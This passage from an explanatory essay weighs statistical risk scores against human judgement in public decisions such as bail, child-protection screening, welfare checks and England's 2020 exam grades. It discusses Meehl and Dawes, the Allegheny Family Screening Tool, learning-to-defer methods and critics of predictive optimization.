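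| Pupil | Absence | Low marks | Failed courses | Equal weights | Absence counted twice | Low marks counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Ben, who is moderately worse than average on everything, comes first with any of these weights, and changing the weights only affects the order of the other two. A teacher struck by Ana's 20 missed days might put her first instead. Dawes gives a more general example. If two factors are unrelated, totals that count the first twice still have a correlation of 0.80 with totals that count the second twice. The correlation is higher when the factors tend to rise together, as absence and failed courses probably do.

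With few past cases, the weights from a regression partly reflect chance. Dawes says regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per factor to predict new cases better than equal weights do. In the four comparisons where he could test this, equal weights predicted better in all but the one with 861 psychiatric patients. A welfare agency with hundreds of thousands of past claims should therefore expect regression to do somewhat better, but it may lose little accuracy by using a scale simple enough to add up on paper.

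Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) also find, across earlier reviews, that people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it into a decision.

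### A model of the expert

A model can even be more accurate than the expert whose decisions it imitates. Researchers ask an expert to judge many cases, fit a regression to those judgements without using the outcomes, and then use the regression in the expert's place. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had to tell neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, 26 were less accurate than the models of their own judgements.

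The usual explanation is that the model removes inconsistency. An admissions tutor may generally give grades twice the weight of references, but drift from this when tired or after reading a brilliant application. If the drift has nothing to do with how students turn out, then

accuracy of the judgements = accuracy of the policy × √(share of variation in the judgements that comes from the policy)

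with accuracy measured as a correlation with the outcome. If the tutor's policy would reach 0.50 and accounts for 64% of the variation in her judgements, her judgements reach only 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. A model that applies her policy every time gets the full 0.50.

Dawes and colleagues report that the part of expert judgement that a weighted sum cannot reproduce is consistently unrelated to accuracy, which suggests that the model loses little real insight when it discards the drift. In one apparent exception, a study of 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcies, the officers were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their models. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed the result for most of the officers.

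Most of the gain from these models seems to come from applying almost any sensible rule consistently, rather than from an expert's special wisdom. When Dawes and a colleague assigned the weights at random, keeping only the direction of each factor, the models did about as well on average as the models of the experts.

### Like cases, different officials

Inconsistency is also a matter of fairness, because what happens to a person may depend on which official handles the case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three. A score removes this variation. Any clerk who correctly fills in the Public Safety Assessment for a given defendant will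 get the same numbers.

In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Sunstein adds that an algorithm can avoid errors that many officials share. He draws on a simulation of bail decisions in New York to argue that judges give too much weight to the current charge.

Treating like cases alike does not guarantee treating them well, since a bad rule produces the same mistake in every similar case. But that mistake is much easier to find in the records than errors scattered among hundreds of officials, and an agency can correct it for everybody by changing the rule.

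### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The decision depends on a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released.
2. The agency can measure the outcome.
3. A model predicts the outcome more accurately than officials do.
4. Officials who override the model make its predictions less accurate on average.
5. The agency should therefore bar overrides or keep them rare.

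An agency that accepted every step but the fourth could still let officials correct the model. The argument also assumes that accuracy matters more than whatever people value in being judged by a person. Dawes defends this assumption on ethical grounds. He recalls a rejected applicant who complained that a university had judged her on "mere numbers", without an interview. He replies that her grades recorded years of work, and that no evidence suggests a half-hour interview would have been a better or fairer guide. He argues that if adding up a few numbers is the most accurate method available, using anything else is "cheating the people we serve". The philosophers Bishop and Trout similarly recommend that experts sometimes let a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve" decide their cases.

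Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics can guide decisions about a unique person, contrary to a common objection. Their example is a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who may choose between a revolver with one live round in its six chambers and a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once.

### The man with the broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should override the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. The equation doesn't account for casts, so following it would be absurd.

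Grove and Meehl warn against treating ordinary cases like the one with the hip cast. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees on what it prevents. When a parole board member overrides a score because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its connection to reoffending are doubtful. People also remember the exceptions they got right better than the ones they got wrong.

An override of a yes-or-no prediction is right only when the formula is wrong, so each right override adds one correct prediction and each wrong one removes one. Discretion therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is hard to achieve against a good formula. When the cinema equation gives people an 84% chance of going, someone who overrode it at random would be right 16% of the time. To reach 50%, they would need a fact at least 5.25 times as common among people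 who stay at home as among people who go (84 ÷ 16). A hip cast easily meets that threshold, but a tired voice on the telephone probably does not.

The required share changes when one error is worse than the other. Suppose officials in the hypothetical benefit office remove some of the 150 flagged claims from the review list, and letting a wrong claim through does three times as much harm as examining a correct one. In the table, examining one correct claim counts as 1 unit of harm.

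| Right overrides out of 100 | Net gain if both errors are equally bad | Net gain if letting a wrong claim through is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −140 |
| 50 | 0 | −100 |
| 60 | +20 | −60 |
| 75 | +50 | 0 |
| 90 | +80 | +60 |

Since 60% of the office's flags are false, officials who removed flags at random would be right 60% of the time. Most of their overrides would be correct, but they would still make things worse, because at this ratio of harms they need to be right more than 75% of the time.

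Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue that professionals are usually wrong when they depart from the formula. If professionals were right in most of these cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they seldom are. This argument holds for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. Where the two methods tied, the professionals must have been right in about half of their disagreements with the formula, so following it would have saved money without improving accuracy.

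The inference also covers every disagreement, including those that come from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that deliberate exceptions for something like a broken leg might help but be outnumbered by these inconsistencies. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that if research confirmed this possibility, professionals should learn to trust the formula in general and set a high threshold for departing from it.

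A few experiments have let people see a formula's answer and try to improve on it. In one, participants guessed which baseball players had won an award, after learning that a simple rule based on team standings was right 70% of the time. Novices did worse than the rule, and experts did worse still, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have run such experiments in only a few contexts, and guessing past award winners is very different from deciding on parole.

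When places are limited, an exception for one person also takes a place from somebody else. Dawes points out that a university that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent must reject a higher-scoring one, who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked. At Oregon, he secretly passed his committee some applicants who had fallen below the cut-off but seemed to have unusual strengths. None was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. This result shows that the cut-off matched what the committee would have done, but not how the rejected applicants would have fared.

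### What supporters require of the formula

Supporters think a formula must meet certain conditions. Dawes requires factors that bear on the outcome in a known direction, so that more of each reliably means more or less risk. People have to choose these factors. Anyone who fits weights to past cases must also check that the weights work on new ones. Grove and Meehl would let an agency borrow a formula from elsewhere unless it has reason to think its own cases are very different. They say a clerk could check the formula by counting its right and wrong predictions over a couple of years.

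If officials believe they know something important that the formula leaves out, Dawes and colleagues want the agency to record it and test it as a new factor, even if it is an interviewer's overall impression. The formula would then weight an official's hunch about a prisoner by how well such hunches have predicted outcomes in the agency's records. This only works for information that comes up often enough to test, so a rare fact like the hip cast still needs an exception. Dawes and colleagues also want agencies to update the formula as conditions change.

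Dawes recommends weighting factors equally even when nobody can yet measure the goal, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment, provided people agree on which factors matter. A university that followed this advice would treat applicants consistently, but it could not check whether the formula predicted better than its professors. An agency that can measure the outcome still needs evidence from its own field that the model does better than its officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between tools and people in criminal courts have given mixed results.

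## The case for a human decision informed by a score

With most of the tools used in criminal courts, an official sees the score and makes the decision. Supporters of this arrangement argue that officials have information the tool lacks and can use it to improve on the tool's predictions. They can accept Meehl's findings, because their case does not require officials to forecast better than the tool on their own. They add that many decisions have purposes besides prediction, and that somebody should have to answer for the result.

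### What the tool and the official each know

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the argument about information in notation. The tool's prediction is f(X), where f is a fixed rule and X is the recorded facts about a case, such as age and pending charges. The official's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where g is her own way of combining the inputs, U is unrecorded information, and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue. The studies that followed Meehl suggest that f usually combines the recorded facts better than g does.

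An official who sees the score has both f(X) and the unrecorded information U, so she can in principle predict better than the tool alone or than she would unaided. She does better than the tool if using U corrects more of its predictions than her noise spoils, and better than she would unaided if the score corrects more of her mistakes than it introduces by leading her to abandon sound judgements. Extra information does not guarantee either result. A hotline worker may hear something alarming on the phone without knowing whether it makes this family riskier than others with the same record.

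Suppose an official would get 70 of 100 cases right without a tool, and a tool that makes yes-or-no predictions gets 75 of them right. When the official uses the tool, she notices a relevant unrecorded fact in 10 of the 25 cases it gets wrong and corrects the prediction, but she also wrongly overrides n of its 75 correct predictions. Together they get 85 − n cases right.

| Correct predictions wrongly overridden (n) | Pair is right in | Compared with the tool alone (75) | Compared with the official alone (70) |
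|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | +10 | +15 |
| 5 | 80 | +5 | +10 |
| 10 | 75 | 0 | +5 |
| 15 | 70 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 | 65 | −10 | −5 |

The official's discretion stops adding anything to the score at n = 10, and the score stops helping her at n = 15. Between those points she decides better with the score than without it, but the agency would get more predictions right by following the score alone. Researchers who only compared officials with and without the tool would call it a success without having tested the score on its own.

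At n = 10, half of her overrides are right. This is the same break-even point as in Meehl's cinema example when both kinds of error are equally bad. A weak tool leaves more room for discretion than a strong one because it makes more errors for her to correct and fewer correct predictions for her to overturn.

### Purposes other than prediction

Even a perfect forecast would not settle some decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, neither of which is a prediction about the defendant's next arrest. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection hotline tool in Colorado, gives another example. A child whose family has a long history with the agency will probably get a high score, but workers still should not investigate if the caller does not describe abuse or neglect as defined by state law.

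Officials may also care about risks the tool measures badly. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research on hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the risk calculated from administrative records.

Someone who wants scores to decide could reply that the agency should write its other purposes as rules and apply them to everyone. That seems right for the legal definition of neglect, which staff could check before running any model. Retribution is harder to turn into a rule, because people disagree about what a particular offender deserves and no file records the correct answer.

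Supporters also want a named person to answer for each decision. A parent can ask a supervisor for her reasons, and a court can question her about them. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes a couple whose baby Allegheny County took into custody in 2021. According to their lawyer, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the score. If the lawyer's account is right, the parents were given a reason they could not dispute.

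Involving a person in the procedure does not by itself ensure that someone will answer for the decision. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a person share decisions. *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"* (2020), an article on English child protection, proposes treating the score as evidence, so that parents, their advisers and the court could examine it and any change a social worker made to it. Few parents in the United States have that chance. An ACLU lawyer told ABA Journal she knew of no agency that tells investigated parents their score.

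### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs the best-known example of this design. Since August 2016 its hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county sought proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the county's Department of Human Services.

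Until then the county had no assessment tool. Screeners had to review a family's records but could not make sense of everything in them, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). They sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. If the model assigned these risk levels, the figures show that screeners disagreed with it, but not that they were wrong.

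The tool uses the county's data warehouse, which links the files of many public services. Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) lists birth, Medicaid (public health insurance), substance abuse, mental health, jail and probation records among its sources. The developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 facts available for each. The model they launched used more than 100 of these, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017).

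The first version of the tool predicted both a new referral and removal from home. The county dropped new referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's web page loosely calls this outcome "harm".

Staff use the score only for what Pennsylvania calls general protective services reports. These mostly concern neglect, and the county may investigate or dismiss them. They made up 79% of referrals in 2017. Reports of physical and sexual abuse go through a separate process.

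For each report, a screener takes the caller's account, checks it against official records and adds any other relevant people in the household. She then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Under the policy the county described in 2024, the score and the children's ages determine what she sees next.

| Score | Children in the household | Screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" instead of a number | Investigate |
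| 1–12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | The score | None |

A household that scores 10 and includes a four-year-old therefore gets a score but no default decision. Supervisors may override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with the default to investigate in 61% of cases from December 2016 to November 2018. Another study, which the county also cites, found that supervisors overrode only about a quarter of such defaults, so the rate may have varied with the period or how researchers counted.

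Once staff decide to investigate, the score is no longer used. The investigator does not see it, so it cannot influence her view of the family. DWP similarly withholds risk ratings from the employees who review advances.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the tool is meant to help when the call itself is inconclusive or incomplete. Here the records fill gaps in what the official has heard, which reverses the argument from information. Screeners also seem to have kept using their own judgement, since their decisions fitted the correct scores better than the wrong ones that a glitch displayed.

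The county still uses the tool. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. A lawyer for some of the families told ABA Journal that the department opened a formal investigation that February, but the department would not comment. In July 2026 PMC Intelligence Desk, which opposes such tools, wrote that the inquiry had produced no public findings.

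### What to show, and when

An agency that wants advice rather than automation can show its officials a score, a recommendation or both. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation that accompanies the Public Safety Assessment is either cash bail or release without it, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). A recommendation sets the same threshold for all officials, but if they see only a score, each has to choose a threshold.

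Scores are also easy to misread. On the Colorado hotline tool's scale of 1 to 20, a score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a 20 means 48%. A worker who took 15 out of 20 to mean 75% would overestimate the risk more than fivefold. The screen shows the probability in a corner and most prominently displays the highest score of any child in the household.

Officials may not use the full range of scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. An agency might therefore lose little by showing only extreme scores, where Allegheny's two protocols already concentrate the tool's influence.

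The timing of the score matters because people who see it first can give too little weight to what they learn afterwards. In Colorado, the team hears the full account of the call read aloud before anyone consults the score. An agency could go further and have staff record a provisional decision before they see the score. It could later use these records to check whether the score had improved their decisions. But people who have written down a decision may then defend it.

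Sometimes the best choice is to show nothing. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information in a given kind of case as

value = error rate without the information − error rate with it

The best policy is to show the information wherever this value is positive, starting with the cases where it is largest if the agency can show it in only some of them. In the invented hotline below, the best choice is different for each type of case.

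| Type of case | Errors without the score | Errors with the score | Value | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague call, long family record | 30% | 20% | +10 points | Yes |
| Detailed call, thin record | 15% | 18% | −3 points | No |
| Clear emergency | 2% | 2% | 0 | No benefit |

An agency can estimate these rates only if it has seen similar cases handled both with and without a score. If the estimates are poor, it may show scores where they do harm and get worse results than if it had shown none. In two experiments, Giacchetta and colleagues compared a learned policy of this kind with letting participants choose when to see the advice. The policy did at least as well, though its advantage varied with the task. Participants seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it, so an agency that decides for its staff when to show scores may lose some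 of the benefit.

### Learning to defer

An agency can also let the classifier decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to improve the accuracy and fairness of people and models working together. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag treated the prediction and the choice of who decides as one problem, so a model could learn both.

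The simplest rule sends a case to an official whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Learning to defer also takes into account how likely the official is to be right. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the official 55% in one kind of case, while in another the model is right 80% of the time and the official 95%. A confidence threshold of 70% would send the first kind to the official and leave the second to the model, so the less accurate of the two would decide every case. With 100 cases of each kind, that gives 55 + 80 = 135 right answers, compared with 60 + 95 = 155 if each kind goes to whichever is more accurate.

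Developers usually set the share of cases that the model will decide. If they set it at 90%, no official considers the cases of nine people in ten, and only the remaining tenth benefit from an official's attention to other purposes and personal accountability. An agency can reduce this loss of protection by automating only favourable decisions, as DWP does when it automatically approves requests for advances that no fraud control has flagged.

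The calculation also assumes that officials do as well on the cases passed to them as they did on an ordinary mix, which may be false. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods, which choose the cases to pass to a person, on chest X-rays. About 3% of the scans in the training data belonged to the rarer class. The target was to pass on 10% of all scans, but the methods passed on 38–48% of those in the rarer class.

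Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not. People whose images were overwhelmingly of one type classified that type less accurately than people given a balanced set. This is probably because they expected a mixture and began to doubt correct answers that kept coming out the same, as students do when the answer to a multiple-choice test is "B" five times in a row. Classifying galaxies is very different from assessing families, but fraud officers who see only suspicious claims might start to doubt themselves in the same way.

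### When overrides undo the gain

Practitioners who override a tool's rating can lose the accuracy it adds. *Better Decisions for Children with "Big Data"* cites a study of California's family risk assessment in which predictions were no better than chance where practitioners had overridden the tool. A study of the Level of Service Inventory also found that overrides reduced accuracy, and that practitioners usually raised the risk level. The article cites only one favourable study, in which overrides improved predictions when practitioners lowered the risk level of certain sex offenders, but not when they raised it.

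The article attributes the pattern to caution. Practitioners expect blame if someone they rated as low risk goes on to do serious harm, while an unnecessary investigation rarely makes the news. This is a problem for supporters of discretion, because the personal accountability they value also pushes practitioners towards caution. An agency could require a second signature to raise a risk level but not to lower one. This would need great care in child protection, where a wrongly lowered score can leave a child in danger.

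Supporters reply that officials can learn to use a score well, and that agencies can test whether they do. Allegheny has room for improvement. Researchers who interviewed screeners there found that the screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and that staff had rerun it with slightly different entries to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. In 2024 the county planned a training module for new staff, and feedback for screeners on which kinds of override tend to improve decisions and which tend to weaken them. It was also considering separate scores for different outcomes.

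To test such changes, an agency can randomly choose the cases in which officials see the advice. Court data don't show how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved without it, a problem known as selective labels, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show how random assignment gets round this. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and release 700 defendants without bail in each group. Of those released, 140 are rearrested in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it.

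Wrong releases have fallen by 20, and the number of released defendants who stay out of trouble has risen from 560 to 580. Since the assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if 20 more of them were released, 20 fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. The score has therefore prevented about 40 errors, even though nobody knows how many errors the judges made in total.

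The same data can show in which cases to give a judge a recommendation and when the judge should follow it. They are less informative about letting the tool decide, because it did not decide any of the cases. The method gives only a range for the difference that letting it decide would make.

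## The case against deciding about people by prediction

When an agency uses a score to make or inform a decision, it treats a prediction about a person as a reason for what it does to them. Some critics reject this, at least for decisions as serious as jailing a defendant or investigating a family. Many argue that the tools cannot do what their developers promise, while others would object even if they could.

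### Eight systems and seven flaws

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, named the practice so that they could criticise it as a whole. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then using that prediction to decide about them. A college does this if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a fixed test-score cut-off or uses a model that imitates its admissions officers' past decisions. Automated essay marking falls outside the definition because it imitates examiners. Benefit checks are a borderline case because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it, but most of the criticisms apply to them too.

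Wang and three colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They closely examined eight deployed systems, chosen because they were well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. Three of the eight are COMPAS, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and Navigate, which universities use to predict which students will drop out. The others predict job performance, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life-insurance risk. Developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and savings in staff time, and the researchers list seven flaws that they think defeat these promises.

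The most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a university can tutor only one of two students. One has a 90% chance of leaving because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring would not change that. The other has a 60% chance because he is failing mathematics, and tutoring would halve it. Choosing the student with the higher risk would not help either of them stay. Decisions can also alter the outcome being predicted, as when a court sets higher bail because of a risk score and the higher bail makes reoffending more likely. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any real problem like this.

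Recorded outcomes such as arrests may be poor stand-ins for what a tool is meant to predict. A tool can also be inaccurate when the people it scores differ from those in its training data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the cases its developers used, so the tool greatly overstates the risk and courts detain too many people. Many social outcomes may be hard to predict by any method. And if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated tool generally cannot have the same false positive rate for both.

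The remaining flaws concern appeals and gaming. People with wrong scores need an explanation and a way to correct the score, and the staff needed to provide both reduce the promised savings. Wang and colleagues report that a Dutch welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. Scoring also gives people a reason to be selective about what they reveal. The COMPAS questionnaire has asked defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most could probably guess which answer would help them.

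Wang and colleagues trace each of these flaws to a step that every developer has to take, such as choosing an outcome, collecting past cases or acting on the score, rather than to engineering mistakes. Repairs are possible, but they tend to remove the tool's appeal. A university could run an experiment to find out which students benefit from tutoring, but it might wait years for the results and could no longer simply buy a ready-made model.

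The researchers looked for the seven flaws in each of the eight systems and found at least partial evidence in all 56 cases. They rated the evidence as concrete in 22 cases and partial or circumstantial in 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which other researchers have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22. The researchers attribute the gaps in evidence to secretive developers and a shortage of research. The next tool will probably have similar problems, but we can't conclude that it will do worse than the officials or rules it replaces, because the researchers did not assess those for the same flaws.

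Wang and colleagues conclude that systems that decide about people by prediction are "presumptively illegitimate". An agency should have to answer 27 questions about a tool's flaws before deploying it, so that campaigners don't have to prove harm afterwards. The presumption matters more for burdens such as detention than for opportunities such as a university place. The 2024 journal version of their paper says that the practice fails "on its own terms". Much of their argument would therefore not apply to a tool that really was as accurate, fair and cheap as its developer promised.

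### Causes instead of forecasts

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, object to using risk assessments in criminal justice to forecast, a purpose they say the debate about bias and accuracy takes for granted. In the 1920s, assessments were meant to help find suitable treatment for offenders. The regression tools that followed in the 1970s relied on facts that nobody can change, mainly age and criminal record. A court could use these tools to decide whom not to release, but not to learn how to make anyone less likely to reoffend.

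Later tools added factors that a probation service can try to change, such as unemployment and drug use. Developers still chose these factors by regression, which finds correlates of rearrest that are not necessarily causes. Barabas and colleagues give the example of heavy policing, which leads to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, and a probation officer may send people to therapy for it. If the policing stays the same, the therapy will not reduce arrests.

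They want courts to use data to find out what works, preferably through randomised trials. Machine learning could suggest which factors to test, but it would not score defendants. One large survey they cite found that only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes were randomised. A new drug, by contrast, cannot reach American patients without trials.

A trial that shows that text reminders reduce missed court dates does not say which defendants need more than a reminder. To answer that, a court would have to estimate, for each kind of defendant,

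effect of a reminder = chance of missing court without it − chance of missing court with it

Both terms on the right are predictions from what similar people did. The proposal changes what courts predict, and may well improve it, but courts would still be predicting. The working paper discussed in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes the same approach, criticising isolated prediction tasks in order to build and deploy predictive systems differently.

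### Rationing help and watching the poor

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks asks who gets scored. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), she argues that agencies use automated tools to ration scarce help and to police the people who ask for it. One of her cases is a Los Angeles system that ranks homeless people for housing. Another is the Allegheny tool, and Wang and colleagues draw on her account of it.

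Allegheny County has records of families who use public services, but not of those who pay for therapy privately. A parent who uses a public clinic therefore adds to the family's file, and the county's model may detect poverty instead of danger to a child. Eubanks also argues that a high score brings scrutiny, which makes the child's removal more likely, so the model can help produce the outcome it predicts. Parents who feel watched may avoid services and neighbours that could help them.

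The county limits the effect of scrutiny by hiding the score from investigators, but an investigation that began because of a score can still find problems that nobody would have looked for in a richer family. The county could correct the imbalance by acquiring private medical records, but that would put more families under surveillance. As for rationing, if 1,000 people need 100 flats, somebody has to choose among them with or without a model. Eubanks's deeper objection is to the shortage, and she worries that an orderly ranking makes it easier for everyone else to accept. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave such structural criticisms out of their case, because an official deciding whether to buy a tool can seldom act on them.

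### England's exam grades in 2020

The argument from individual justice is that no agency should treat a person according to what similar people did. England came close to treating a whole year group this way in 2020. The government cancelled summer exams because of the pandemic, but students still needed grades, especially for A levels, the exams taken at about 18 on which most university offers depend.

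Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, and that their predictions tend to be generous. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

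The model first predicted how many students at a school would get each grade in a subject. It used the school's results from earlier years, adjusted if the new students had done better or worse in previous exams than their predecessors. The exam boards then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

| Grade | Number given by teachers | Number predicted from past results | Ranks that receive it |
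|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 1 | 0 | – |
| A | 2 | 0 | – |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1–4 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 5–12 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 13–18 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 19–20 |

The best student gets a B, although her teachers gave her an A* and ranked her first, because the school had no grade above a B to award. The adjustment for previous exams would not help her much, because her own excellent record would barely move the class average. At a school that usually got several A*s, the same student could have received one. Her grade might also have been higher at a school with fewer than 15 students in the subject, because the model gave more weight to teachers' grades there.

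Ofqual used a statistical standardisation model, not a learned classifier. The model predicted results for a group and relied on teachers to rank the students within it, rather than learning from past students which personal facts go with which grades. A dropout model at least uses a pupil's own absences and marks, whereas Ofqual's used little about a student beyond her place in the ranking. This makes it an unusually clear case of judging a person by other people's results.

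On 13 August 2020, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports that 35.6% fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. About 2% rose. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that 27.6% of grades were A or A*, compared with 37.7% of those the teachers had proposed.

Ofqual had known that strong students at schools with weak past results were at risk. Its chair, Roger Taylor, estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades (*Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*). He said Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades to change, so it relied on appeals. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it took them down that night after the education secretary objected. By then it expected these appeals to return 85–90% of students to their teachers' grades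 and leave a minority without that option. On the evening of 16 August it decided to use the teachers' grades instead, and the government announced the change the next day. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) records Taylor's explanation to MPs of the failure. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would sit the exam and miss the grade. The model in effect picked 200 in advance, although all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. Taylor said in his written statement that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, and that students lacked "the ability to affect their fate by demonstrating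 their skills and knowledge".

Taylor had an interest in blaming the task rather than his organisation's design, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also introduced and withdrew similar models. Ofqual's model was also not wildly inaccurate by its own tests. On 2019 data, it came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. Accuracy to within one grade is a loose standard when a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

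### Replies to the critics

Officials also generalise from past cases. A judge who detains a defendant because he has missed court before is relying on what other defendants did, and the teachers who predicted an A* had earlier classes in mind. If individual justice rules out all such reasoning, it rules out most decisions about people's futures, whoever makes them. This objection does not defeat a narrower version of the argument, which is that people must have a fair chance to affect the result by what they do themselves. An exam gives them that chance, a score based on their own convictions gives them some of it, and a grade limited by their school's past results gives them almost none. The argument is also much weaker when an agency is offering help, since a student who gets free tutoring because similar students failed has little reason to object.

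An agency can count a model's errors only if it can find out the right answers, which weakens one argument for scores. Supporters say that agencies can count a model's errors but rarely count an official's. On results day, Ofqual could say how many of the teachers' grades it had changed and by how much. Nobody had comparable figures for how generous each school's teachers had been, and a student with a strict teacher could not easily show it. But Ofqual's figures measured departures from the teachers' grades, not errors, because students sat no exam against which to check either set of grades. The same problem arises whenever a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as when a court detains someone and cannot learn what they would have done if released.

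Refusing a tool also leaves the existing practice in place. In England the alternative was the teachers' grades, and students whose teachers had marked them down unfairly found it hard to appeal because they had no independent work to point to. One MP told the committee that he was receiving more complaints about the reversal than he had about the original results. An American court that gives up risk scores may go back to cash bail, which Barabas and colleagues themselves call ineffective.

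Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would do serious harm. For scarce places, they suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, or published categories like those for the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. People could understand why healthcare workers and the elderly came first, argue about it and plan around it. They admit that a lottery may not suit bail. The case against prediction is therefore more convincing for a university with too many good applicants than for a court that has to decide today whether to release someone.

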